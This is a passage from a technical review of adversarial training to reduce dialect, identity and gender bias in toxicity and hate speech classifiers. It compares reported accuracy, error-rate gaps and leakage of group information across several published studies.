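Iftimie and Zinn did measure both dialects in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), which dates from December 2020. They trained RoBERTa on Founta tweets using either gradient reversal or alternating updates, the latter with α = 0.05, as Xia and colleagues had. They used equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets, either with the natural mix of labels, in which AAE tweets are more often labeled abusive, or with the same mix for both dialects.

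With all four Founta labels and the natural mix, neither method helped. The share of AAE tweets wrongly labeled abusive was 8.9% without an adversary, 8.7% with alternating updates and 8.9% with gradient reversal. Iftimie and Zinn call these shares false positive rates, but in their two-label results the error columns and the accuracy add up to 100%. The shares are therefore percentages of all tweets in a dialect, not just the harmless ones, which makes the bias against AAE look smaller than it is.

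The methods had a larger effect when both dialects had the same mix of labels. The gap between the dialects in the share of normal tweets labeled wrongly fell from 19.9 points to 15.0 with alternating updates and 13.5 with gradient reversal. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to about 77% and 74.9%, respectively. But false "hateful" labels on AAE tweets rose from 1.5% of all AAE tweets to 4.4% and 3.4%. The classifiers also made more such mistakes on white-aligned tweets, so part of the narrowing came from more errors on those tweets.

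The benefit largely disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn merged the four labels into two, toxic and non-toxic, the usual task for a toxicity classifier. With the natural mix, the gap in false positive rates was 10.7 points without an adversary and nearly 12 with either gradient reversal or alternating updates. With the equal mix, the gap was 9.8 points without an adversary, 9.2 with gradient reversal and 11.2 with alternating updates.

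The adversary's accuracy suggests why the natural mix gave such poor results. On the four-label task, it ended up identifying the dialect correctly only 25% of the time with gradient reversal and 27% with alternating updates. Because there are only two dialects, flipping its answers would make them right about three-quarters of the time. Its average accuracy across the two dialects was similarly low, so it wasn't just guessing the rarer one. Iftimie and Zinn read the low accuracy as success in hiding the dialect, but the encoder had disguised the dialect from one particular adversary without removing it. This is the overshoot that an earlier section described for gradient reversal.

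Iftimie and Zinn also read some of the tweets that the new classifiers judged differently. Most of the newly flagged harmless tweets looked like ordinary text. Many of the AAE tweets that the new classifiers "correctly" flagged as abusive contained the n-word but did not appear abusive. Because those tweets were labeled abusive, these false alarms were scored as improvements.

### AAEBERT: fairer ratios, more flags

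Okpala, Cheng and colleagues, in *AAEBERT*, tested the method more broadly, on three BERT-type models and eight sets of labeled tweets. AAEBERT is a version of BERT that they trained further on about 1.3 million AAE tweets. It supplied the dialect labels, and the adversary received its representation of each tweet along with the classifier's. This design is odd because the adversary can predict the dialect from AAEBERT's representation, which came from the same model as the labels. It may therefore make little use of the classifier's representation, from which the encoder is supposed to remove dialect information.

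Okpala and colleagues measured bias by running each classifier on 999 AAE tweets and 999 white-aligned tweets from the Blodgett corpus. For each harmful class, they averaged the probabilities the classifier gave and divided the AAE average by the white-aligned average. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The adversary moved most ratios much closer to 1, and Okpala and colleagues conclude that it is effective.

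The averages behind the ratios are less encouraging, as these examples show:

| Model, dataset and class | AAE, before | AAE, after | White-aligned, before | White-aligned, after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTweet, Founta, abuse | 30.2% | 21.5% | 14.8% | 19.9% | 2.05 → 1.08 |
| BERT, Founta, abuse | 25.7% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 2.06 → 1.52 |
| BERTweet, Davidson, offensive | 47.6% | 74.4% | 17.9% | 68.2% | 2.65 → 1.09 |
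| BERT, HatEval, hate | 14.7% | 28.2% | 8.9% | 19.6% | 1.65 → 1.44 |

BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, came to treat the two dialects almost equally on the Davidson data by classifying most tweets in both as offensive. In the last row, the ratio improved even though the gap grew from 5.8 to 8.6 points. Across the three models, the white-aligned average rose in 40 of the 42 such comparisons, and the AAE average rose in 27. Results were again best on the Founta data, where the AAE average fell for all three models and both harmful classes.

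Okpala and colleagues report that performance dropped once the adversary's weight reached 0.5 and that bias began to improve only at about 0.8. In their experiments, then, the adversary reduced bias only at weights that also made the classifier worse. They used a weight of 1 and don't give the classifiers' F1 scores after adversarial training.

### Studies that measure only what remains in the representation

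Two studies from a group in Linz used gradient reversal on the Founta tweets. They report how well an attacker, a separate classifier trained afterwards, can predict the writer's dialect, but not how the toxicity classifier's errors differ between dialects.

*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) is by Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, a different team from the Kumar and colleagues who devised the alternating procedure. In their experiments with BERT-Base, the adversary lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 84.2% and the attacker's accuracy, averaged over the dialects, from 95.9% to 73.0%. With the much smaller BERT-Mini, the classifier's accuracy fell more, from 81.8% to 79.2%. They acknowledge that the method does not directly ensure balanced treatment of the groups.

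Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, also used BERT-Base. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.9%, but the attacker still recovered the dialect 84.5% of the time, down from 93.0%. Two teams with some of the same members therefore applied the same method to the same model and data but removed quite different amounts of dialect information. Hauzenberger and colleagues saw large variation between runs on this dataset and suggest that its small size is the reason.

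The next table brings the results together. Figures are percentages, or percentage points for gaps, and the false positive rates are for Blodgett tweets.

| Study | Training data | Model | Accuracy | False positives on AAE | Gap between dialects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xia and colleagues | Founta | LSTM | 81.2 → 80.3 | 16.4 → 14.3 | Not reported |
| Xia and colleagues | Davidson | LSTM | 91.9 → 90.7 | 23.7 → 24.3 | Not reported |
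| Jin and colleagues | Half of Founta | RoBERTa | 75.7 → 75.3 | 26.4 → 22.9 | Not reported |
| Jin and colleagues | Davidson | RoBERTa | 91.5 → 91.1 | 21.2 → 22.5 | Not reported |
| Iftimie and Zinn, alternating | Founta, two labels, natural mix | RoBERTa | 94.2 → 94.1 | Not reported | 10.7 → 11.8 |
| Iftimie and Zinn, reversal | Founta, two labels, natural mix | RoBERTa | 94.2 → 93.9 | Not reported | 10.7 → 11.7 |
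| Iftimie and Zinn, reversal | Founta, four labels, equal mix | RoBERTa | 77.7 → 74.9 | Not reported | 19.9 → 13.5 (normal tweets given any wrong label) |
| Okpala and colleagues | Founta | BERTweet | Not reported | Not reported | 15.4 → 1.6 (average probability of abuse) |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2023 | Founta | BERT-Base | 84.8 → 84.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues | Founta | BERT-Base | 82.0 → 81.9 | Not reported | Not reported |

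Accuracy usually falls by less than one point, but a small loss is a good result only if the error gap between groups also narrows. In the one study that reports both accuracy and error gaps, the gap narrowed clearly only where accuracy also fell noticeably or where the classifier had four labels to choose from. None of the studies relabeled a sample of AAE tweets to find out how much of the measured loss came from real mistakes rather than from wrong labels in the data.

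### The writer's age and gender

There is less evidence about other traits of the writer. For hate speech, it includes Han, Baldwin and Cohn's 2021 experiment with the writer's age, described earlier, and a comparison of adversarial training with other remedies for age bias, which a later section covers.

Dialect may be an unusually hard case, as work on a task unrelated to toxicity suggests. Kumar and colleagues (the Linz group) trained BERT-Base to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, with adversaries that predicted the author's gender and age.

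| Adversary predicts | Accuracy | Attacker on gender (chance is 50%) | Attacker on age (chance is 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 92.2% | 71.1% | 42.3% |
| Gender | 92.8% | 53.8% | 26.9% |
| Age | 93.8% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Gender and age | 92.4% | 52.0% | 27.4% |

The adversaries removed most of the information about gender and age without reducing accuracy. After the same training, an attacker could still predict dialect in the Founta tweets with 73% accuracy, well above chance. The results probably differ because age and gender are only weakly related to whether a tweet mentions someone, so the encoder can discard them freely, whereas dialect and the toxicity labels are closely linked in the Founta data. The adversary for both gender and age hid age less well than the one for age alone, so developers who want to protect several traits should check each separately.

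## Results when the adversary predicts which group a comment mentions

Training a toxicity classifier against an adversary that predicts which group a comment mentions usually lowers accuracy only slightly. How well it keeps harmless comments from being flagged as toxic is less clear. The most detailed study, on Civil Comments, doesn't report false positive rates by group. Other studies measured gaps between groups, and their results range from no change in false positives to a combined error gap less than half its original size.

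### Hiding the group at three levels

Studies of dialect usually give the adversary one yes-or-no label, but a mention of a group can be described more or less specifically. The harmless comment "Muslims are being attacked daily" mentions some group, a religious group, and Muslims in particular. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, gave a classifier a separate head for each level:

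- The occurrence head predicts whether the comment mentions any identity group.
- The class head predicts which kinds of group it mentions: gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, or disability.
- The identity head predicts which of 24 identities it mentions, such as Muslim, female or Black.

The encoder is BERT, and every head, including the main one, is a single linear layer. The encoder's update has one weight for each level:

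θ_E ← θ_E − μ · (∂L_tox/∂θ_E − λ₁ · ∂L_occurrence/∂θ_E − λ₂ · ∂L_class/∂θ_E − λ₃ · ∂L_identity/∂θ_E)

A positive weight on a head trains the encoder to make that head's predictions worse, as in gradient reversal. A negative weight trains the encoder to make them better, and with a weight of zero the head learns without affecting the encoder. With λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.25, for example, the encoder learns to represent whether a comment mentions a group but not which one. The aim is a classifier that works better on groups missing from its training data.

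Schäfer and colleagues trained on 100,000 Civil Comments and tested on 42,870 others. They report F1 scores, which are high only if the classifier catches most of the toxic comments and most of its flags are correct. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, which left comments that mention religion out of the training data.

| How the encoder was trained | All groups in training | No religion in training: other test comments | No religion in training: religion test comments |
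| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For toxicity only | .64 | .65 | .57 |
| For toxicity only, identity words masked | .55 | .57 | .53 |
| Against occurrence | .63 | .58 | .57 |
| Against identity | .63 | .64 | .59 |
| With occurrence and class, against identity | .63 | .62 | .58 |
| With occurrence, against class and identity | .64 | .63 | .58 |

### Little accuracy lost, but little information removed

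With all groups in the training data, the adversaries lowered performance by at most .01 in these settings, while masking identity words lowered it by .09. But the masking was crude. Schäfer and colleagues adapted a 2022 method by Ramponi and Tonelli, replacing its human check of the word list with an automatic cutoff. This masked 751 words, some of which, such as "world" and "Europe", have little to do with any one identity. Masking only words from a hand-checked list might have lowered performance less.

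Another possible reason the adversary had little effect on accuracy is that there was little identity information to remove. In the classifier trained only for toxicity, the identity head reached an average F1 of just .07 across the 24 identities. Training against it with λ₃ = 0.1 lowered this to .05.

The occurrence head scored .59 on the same classifier, but that score alone doesn't show that the encoder had learned anything about identities. Schäfer and colleagues drew the training data from a set of comments of which 42% mention an identity, so a head that always answered "yes" would also score .59. They take the score as a sign that the classifier had learned identity features by itself.

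The trade-off was clearer when the encoder held more identity information. After the encoder was trained to help the occurrence and class heads, the identity head reached an F1 of .27. An adversary with λ₃ = 0.5 reduced this only to .24. Reducing it to .10 required λ₃ = 3, and toxicity F1 then fell to .61. Removing information about "Muslim" is presumably hard while training for the other heads pushes the encoder to represent "religion".

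### Groups missing from the training data

The second experiment, which tests the method's main purpose, left religion out of the training data. On the 7,514 test comments that mention religion, the ordinary classifier scored .57 and the three classifiers trained against the identity head scored .58 or .59. On the other test comments, those three scored .01 to .03 lower than the ordinary classifier. None of them beat it on the whole test set, where they scored .61 to .63 and it scored .63.

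Training against the occurrence head did worse. It lowered the score on the other test comments by .07 and did not improve the score on religion. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the mention of a group helps the classifier recognize toxicity, even if the particular group should not matter.

Whether a comment mentions a group plausibly matters for detecting hate speech. The European Union's code of conduct defines illegal hate speech as inciting violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, defined by characteristics such as race or religion. "They should all be driven out" fits that definition if it refers to immigrants but not if it refers to wasps. An encoder that hides whether a comment mentions any group makes these two cases harder to tell apart. Group mentions should matter less for a toxicity classifier, because toxicity is a broader category that includes comments that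 mention no group, such as calling someone an idiot.

Differences in base rates could also contribute. The occurrence head trained on both toxic and harmless comments, which pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, even though comments that mention an identity are about twice as likely to be toxic as the rest.

The drop to .58 could also have come from a weight that was too strong for the smaller dataset, or from one unlucky training run. The adversary against occurrence had a weight of 1, ten times the weight of the adversary used against identity alone. With all groups in the training data, the same setting had caused a drop of only .01.

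### How far to trust the gains

Schäfer and colleagues ran each setting only once, so gains of .01 or .02 could easily be due to chance. If about 16% of the religion comments in the test set are toxic, the sampling error of each F1 score is itself about .01. Comparing the classifiers on the same comments removes some of this error, but retraining with a different random start would add more. They also published the weights that scored best on the test set, which slightly favors the adversarial models.

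The scores for single identities are noisy. Among identities with fewer comments, F1 rose in two-thirds of the comparisons, which Schäfer and colleagues read as a sign that the adversarial models rely less on identity words. But on the 280 comments that mention atheists, F1 rose by .10 for one adversarial model and fell by .04 for a similar one. On the 1,065 comments that mention homosexual people, all four adversarial models scored slightly lower than the ordinary classifier (.59 to .61, against .62).

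The adversaries didn't help on other datasets either. Across nine collections of hate speech and other abuse, the ordinary classifier averaged .61 and the adversarial ones averaged .60 or .61. One of the nine, HateCheck, consists of test sentences written to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors and covers a range of identity terms. The ordinary classifier scored .76 on it, and the adversarial ones scored between .74 and .76.

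Neither the paper nor its appendices report false positive rates by group, which is the most important gap in the evidence. F1 can't replace these rates. In the invented example from the first section, the classifier's F1 is .71 for both groups, yet it flags 20% of the harmless comments about group A and only 5% of those about group B. Adversarial training could close or widen that difference with little effect on F1.

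Schäfer and colleagues show three harmless comments that the ordinary classifier flagged and an adversarially trained one did not, including a sarcastic remark that someone surely "has a black friend". They chose these examples because the adversarial model corrected the ordinary classifier's errors, and they don't count how often it introduced new errors.

### Measured gaps on Civil Comments

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, measured false positives on Civil Comments. They trained a small convolutional network, an older kind of text classifier, with an adversary based on Zhang and colleagues' method. They summed the gaps in false positives across genders and sexual orientations, as Dixon and colleagues did across identity terms.

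| | No adversary | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | .957 | .955 |
| Total difference in false positive rates | .197 | .198 |
| Total difference in true positive rates | .311 | .293 |

The classifier lost almost no accuracy, but the false positive gaps between groups did not shrink. The only reduction in bias was a small one: the classifier caught toxic comments more evenly across groups.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the adversary could learn little about gay or transgender people because it trained only on comments with identity labels, most of which mentioned men or women. Their other experiment, in which a model predicted people's occupations from biographies, gives this some support. It involved only men and women, and the adversary reduced the total difference in true positive rates from .131 to .114, while accuracy fell from 78.7% to 77.3%. Balancing the adversary's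 comments across identities, as an earlier section recommends, would test this explanation directly.

Unexpectedly, the adversary also raised the share of test examples that the network provably classified correctly under any allowed swap of words for near-synonyms, from 27% to 64%. This suggests that the classifier depended less on individual words. However, its false positives did not become more even across groups. A later section covers another experiment on these comments, which used the adversary as a baseline for a different remedy.

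### Male and female words in tweets

An adversary for a narrower attribute gave better results. In *Adversarial Discriminator to Mitigate Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park and Cho wanted to reduce a classifier's bias between tweets that contain male words, such as "he" or "father", and tweets that contain female words. They used word lists to assign the gender labels, so the method needed no annotators.

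The starting model was fBERT, a version of BERT trained further on offensive tweets. An autoencoder's encoder compresses fBERT's representation of a tweet from 768 numbers to 400, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the original. The adversary learns to predict the gender of the tweet's gendered words. Its weights are then fixed while the encoder trains to make the adversary's predictions match randomly assigned genders. Averaged over many tweets, this has the same effect as the 50/50 target described earlier. The adversary isn't trained on tweets that have no gendered words or have both male and female ones.

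Park and Cho tested the method on four sets of tweets. OLID contains offensive tweets, while CMSB and the Waseem data focus on sexism. All figures are percentages, and the gaps are summed across the groups.

| Dataset | AUC | False positive gap | False negative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta | 93.8 → 93.7 | 2.32 → 1.87 | 3.71 → 3.44 |
| OLID | 84.1 → 82.3 | 0.63 → 0.33 | 3.47 → 0.20 |
| CMSB | 96.5 → 95.1 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 9.54 → 3.21 |
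| Waseem | 90.8 → 90.5 | 1.57 → 0.45 | 9.35 → 3.85 |

Every gap between groups narrowed, and AUC fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The false positive gaps were small to begin with, so the larger benefit was in missed abuse, which Wang and Song found to be the larger problem.

It is uncertain how much of this came from the adversary. When Park and Cho removed it in a separate test on the Founta tweets, the false positive gap rose from 1.84 to 2.50 points, but the false negative gap stayed at 3.46. The adversary therefore reduced only the false positive gap on that dataset. They don't report the same test for the other three datasets, where the false negative gap narrowed most.

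On the Founta tweets, the false positive gap was smallest, at 1.41 points, when the adversary had half the standard weight, and it grew to 2.21 points at double the standard weight. Removing the decoder reduced AUC to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing.

Park and Cho also built versions of the datasets in which each sentence with gendered words appears in both a male and a female form. On these paired sentences, the method narrowed six of the eight gaps and widened two, but most were already tiny. Without the method, the false positive gap for the Founta data was 0.26 points, compared with 2.32 on the real tweets. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from differences in what the tweets said, not from the gendered words.

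The method also did not produce good results on tweets with LGBT-related words. The adversary had learned to detect only male and female words, so its training did not push the encoder to treat other identities equally.

### Training with few toxicity labels

Shayesteh (2023), in *Social Fairness in Semi-Supervised Toxicity Text Classification*, tested whether an adversary also works when only a few thousand comments have toxicity labels. The classifiers learn partly from unlabeled comments. A generator network produces fake representations, and a second network learns to distinguish them from those of real comments and to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. GANBERT uses the generator's output directly, while NDAGAN mixes it with representations of real comments to make the fakes more realistic.

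After this training, Shayesteh discards the generator and adds an adversary that predicts whether the comment mentions gender and whether it mentions race. The resulting models are FairGANBERT and FairNDAGAN. For comparison, Shayesteh also applies the same adversary to DistilBERT without using any unlabeled comments.

The models in the next table were trained with about 3,080 toxicity labels, except in the last row, where DistilBERT had all the labels. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, and the other dataset contains Wikipedia comments. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing scores 50%. Each gap compares comments that mention gender (or race) with comments that don't. It is the difference in their false positive rates plus the difference in their true positive rates, so its maximum is 2.

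| Model | HateXplain: balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Wikipedia: balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDAGAN → FairNDAGAN | 76.1 → 74.8 | .10 → .04 | .14 → .07 | 87.5 → 87.4 | .18 → .08 | .10 → .09 |
| GANBERT → FairGANBERT | 75.5 → 74.7 | .10 → .02 | .16 → .07 | 86.7 → 78.8 | .22 → .07 | .14 → .07 |
| DistilBERT, few labels | 75.2 → 73.9 | .15 → .10 | .12 → .11 | 90.3 → 88.1 | .17 → .09 | .13 → .05 |
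| DistilBERT, all labels | 78.1 → 76.1 | .07 → .05 | .15 → .11 | 91.2 → 91.7 | .05 → .04 | .10 → .08 |

These improvements, averaged over five runs, are among the largest in any study of identity mentions. On HateXplain, balanced accuracy fell by one or two points and ordinary accuracy by two or three. The effect on accuracy was less predictable on the Wikipedia comments. FairGANBERT lost 7.9 points of balanced accuracy in the experiment shown, which used all the remaining comments (more than 90,000) as unlabeled data. With 50,000 unlabeled comments, it gained 1.9 points over GANBERT, and the gender gap still fell from .22 to .11.

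The way Shayesteh chose the final models probably exaggerates the improvement in fairness. The adversarial stage produced versions of each classifier over 20 epochs, and Shayesteh kept the version with the smallest gaps, as long as its accuracy was no more than 7% below that of the best earlier version. Shayesteh measured those gaps on the same test set used for the published results, but chose the models without an adversary for their accuracy.

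Selection like this can shrink the reported gap even if the adversary has no effect. Suppose the gap varied randomly between versions, with an average of .12 and a standard deviation of .04. The smallest of 20 independent values would then be about .045 on average. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the real effect is probably weaker, but selection could still account for a good part of the drops in the table. Choosing the version on separate validation data would avoid the problem.

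Some of the smallest gaps also come from classifiers that barely work. With only 154 toxicity labels from HateXplain, the adversary cut DistilBERT's gender gap from .12 to .01 and its race gap from .10 to .02, but balanced accuracy fell from 64.4% to 53.3%, close to chance. A classifier that can hardly tell toxic comments from harmless ones has little opportunity to treat groups differently, and Shayesteh warns that small gaps in such cases can be a sign of underfitting.

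The adversary in these experiments doesn't match the fairness measure either. Shayesteh aims for equalized odds, but the adversary receives only the representation, not the true toxicity label, so its training pushes towards demographic parity. The thesis also adds the two kinds of error together, which hides whether the adversary reduced wrongful flags or evened out the detection of real abuse.

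The adversary's labels showed only whether a comment mentioned a broad category such as gender, but the gaps for particular groups within the category usually narrowed too. With 154 labels from HateXplain, for example, the gap for comments about homosexual people, which the thesis counts under gender, fell from .18 with NDAGAN to .12 with FairNDAGAN. There were exceptions, especially for racial groups when labels were scarce. Some of these groups' gaps grew while the overall race gap shrank. Developers who have only coarse identity labels can therefore train against a broad category, but they still need to measure the error rates for each group within it.

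## Checking what group information remains, and whether it matters

When the adversary can no longer predict the group, the encoder may still hold the information in a form that this adversary can't use. In several experiments, an attacker trained afterwards recovered it from the finished representation. But the remaining information does not always make decisions unfair. In one experiment, a tweet's dialect stayed almost as easy to recover as before, yet the gap in true positive rates between dialects fell by more than half. Developers therefore need to test the representation and the decisions separately.

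Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that label tweets as happy or sad, or sort biographies by occupation. None of the toxicity studies described so far reports both an attacker's accuracy and the error-rate gaps.

### The two tests

To test the representation:

1. Freeze the trained encoder and discard the adversary.
2. Collect comments with group labels that the encoder did not train on. Take equal numbers from each group and, within each group, equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.
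3. Run the comments through the encoder and train an attacker to predict the group from most of the resulting representations.
4. Measure the attacker's accuracy on the rest, which should come from other writers. Chance is 50%.
5. Repeat with several kinds of attacker, at least one of them nonlinear.
6. Do the same for an encoder trained without an adversary.

The balance in step 2 matters because the representation has to contain information about toxicity. Suppose that 71% of AAE tweets and 30% of other tweets are labeled toxic, as in the earlier estimate for the Founta data. An attacker that guessed "AAE" for every toxic tweet and "other" for the rest would be right 70.5% of the time without detecting any dialect. Unless the Linz group balanced its tweets as in step 2, much of its attacker's 73% accuracy on the Founta tweets could have come from toxicity.

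To test the decisions, developers run the whole classifier on labeled comments from each group and compare false positive and true positive rates at the threshold they plan to use. Estimating the false positive rate precisely requires enough harmless comments from each group. If the actual rate is 20%, an estimate from 49 harmless comments has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000.

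The two tests are linked because, as explained earlier, the best possible attacker's accuracy limits the gap between groups. With equal-sized groups, guaranteeing a false positive gap of at most 5 points requires that this attacker be right no more than 52.5% of the time on harmless comments. The same rule can reveal a weak attacker. If the gap is 15 points, guessing the group from the classifier's flags alone is right 57.5% of the time, so an attacker that scores 52% on the same comments has missed some of the group information.

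### An adversary at 49% and an attacker at 56%

Elazar and Goldberg trained LSTM encoders with gradient reversal on about 160,000 tweets per task. One task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, with labels based on emojis that they had removed from the text. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the task label could not be used to predict the group. In the table, each arrow goes from the result without an adversary to the result with one, and all figures are percentages.

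| Task | Protected attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy or sad | Dialect | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mentions a user | Dialect | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mentions a user | Gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mentions a user | Age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

In the first row, the encoder's output still contained group information, although the adversary's accuracy of 49.0% after 50 epochs suggested that all of it had been removed. An attacker of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and an attacker reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed. If the 59.7% attacker were the best possible, the shares of AAE and SAE tweets that a main head labeled happy could still differ by up to 19 points.

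Overfitting doesn't explain the leak, because the encoder had not removed the information even from the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Across the four rows, the attackers were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time.

They also looked for the source of the leak by swapping parts between two encoders, a leaky one (64.5% attacker accuracy) and a better protected one (54.8%). Each encoder has a table of word vectors and a recurrent layer that combines them. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy with the leaky recurrent layer and the protected word vectors, and 59.3% with the opposite combination, so most of the leak came from the recurrent layer.

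Rare words also helped attackers identify dialect. Tweets whose dialect was identified by at least nine of ten attackers contained rarer words than tweets that split the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few updates during training to lose their association with a dialect. Uncommon slang could cause the same problem in toxicity data.

### Making the adversary stronger

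Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, other values of λ and several adversaries at once. The standard setup used an adversary with 300 hidden units and a λ of 1. The table shows the attacker's accuracy, with the best result for each kind of change.

| Adversary | Happy or sad, dialect | Mentions, gender | Mentions, age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
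| 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| λ from 0.5 to 5 | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No setting worked best in every case, and none reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance. The results were also inconsistent. For age, the attacker's accuracy was 54.3% when the adversary had 500 hidden units but 60.2% when it had 5,000, slightly higher than with no adversary. Some of these differences are probably random variation between training runs.

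Stronger adversaries also made the main task harder to learn. With λ = 5, the happy-or-sad classifier never got above 50%. With five adversaries, it stayed at chance for five epochs, then began to learn and ended at 63.8%. With ten, Elazar and Goldberg could not train it. Xia and colleagues' hate speech classifier collapsed in a similar way after six to eight epochs.

The problem was worse when dialect and sentiment were correlated, as dialect and toxicity labels are in the Twitter data. Elazar and Goldberg skewed the training tweets so that 80% of the happy tweets came from one dialect and 80% of the sad tweets came from the other. One standard adversary cut the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. With larger adversaries, the attacker's accuracy was between 63.8% and 69.4%. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to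 58.6%, but the classifier's accuracy dropped to 71.5%.

### Whether the leak carries over to other text

An attacker can also make the problem look worse than it is by learning peculiarities of one dataset. The tweets with gender and age labels came from only 436 people, so an attacker could succeed by learning what these people tweet about. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested the attackers on text from outside the dataset in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*.

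When the encoder was trained without an adversary, the attacker predicted age with 67.9% accuracy on tweets by other people in the same collection, but with 50% to 51% accuracy on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The gender attacker scored 56.8% on the original collection and at most 51.6% on two other sets of tweets. With the adversary, it scored at most 52.6% on those two sets. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak reflects chance patterns in one sample and would not bias decisions on new text.

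The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. An attacker trained on tweets may fail on blogs because people express age differently there, and a new attacker trained on blogs could still succeed. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest dialect, which is more likely to leak in the same way elsewhere because it is a property of the language itself. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping each writer's comments on one side of the split and training the attacker on comments from the site where the classifier will run.

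### Smaller gaps with almost the same leakage

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measured both leakage and error gaps. They used the same training data as in their later work on equal opportunity, where most AAE tweets were happy and most SAE tweets were sad. They froze DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained to predict emojis, and trained two more layers on top. The next table gives averages over ten runs, in percentages or percentage points. The true negative gap is the difference between dialects in the share of sad tweets classified as sad.

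| | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Three diverse adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 71.59 | 74.25 | 74.08 | 74.52 |
| True positive gap | 31.81 | 13.01 | 12.04 | 8.42 |
| True negative gap | 48.41 | 28.55 | 31.76 | 24.74 |
| Attacker on the representation | 85.56 | 84.33 | 85.31 | 84.52 |
| Attacker on the classifier's output | 70.09 | 61.48 | 63.23 | 61.09 |

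Training with one adversary raised accuracy by 2.7 points and cut the gap in true positive rates by more than half. Accuracy rose because the test tweets were balanced, so guessing sentiment from dialect did not help.

Leakage from the representation barely changed, but leakage from the output fell by almost nine points. The error gaps explain nearly all of the output leakage. Without an adversary, the classifier called AAE tweets happy more often than SAE tweets, by 31.81 points among happy tweets and 48.41 points among sad ones, or about 40.1 points overall. Someone who guessed "AAE" for every tweet called happy and "SAE" for every tweet called sad would be right 50 + 40.1/2 = 70.1% of the time, which matches the attacker's score. With one adversary, the same calculation gives 60.4%, close to the measured 61.48%.

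So the training changed the main head's use of dialect more than it changed the amount of dialect information in the representation. Han and colleagues attribute the remaining leakage partly to the frozen encoder. They say an unbiased representation would require fine-tuning the pretrained model against the adversary as well.

Their main proposal concerns the use of several adversaries, which tend to learn the same clues even if they start from different random weights. They add a penalty that makes the adversaries differ:

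L_diff = λ_diff · Σ ‖H_iᵀ H_j‖², summed over all pairs of different adversaries i and j

H_i contains the hidden-layer outputs of adversary i, with one row per tweet. The penalty is zero when every adversary's hidden units are orthogonal to those of the others, so it pushes the adversaries to detect dialect in different ways. The penalty reduced the average true positive gap from 12.04 to 8.42 points and made the results more consistent, lowering the standard deviation from 3.50 to 1.84 points. Using more than three adversaries did not help much. If the penalty was too strong, the adversaries learned too little and both accuracy and fairness got worse.

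As Han and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to about 1, the error gaps narrowed and accuracy rose, but from about 16 upwards the classifier became more biased again. Developers who tune λ should therefore measure the error gaps at each value, because the largest value at which the classifier still trains may not be the fairest.

### How a classifier can use the group and still fool the adversary

Abhinav Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that adversarial training can favor an encoder that uses the group. (Abhinav Kumar did not lead either of the two earlier Kumar studies.) Their argument depends on the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Training with the logistic loss tends to widen the margin even after the classifier gets every example right.

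An invented example shows how this can happen. Each comment has two features, one for how toxic its wording is and one for the group it mentions (+1 for A, −1 for B). The classifier flags comments that score above zero. One scoring rule uses only the wording feature, and the other adds half of the group feature to it.

| Comment | Wording | Group | Score from wording | Score from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
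| Mildly toxic, about A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mildly harmless, about B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Clearly toxic, about B | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Clearly harmless, about A | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |

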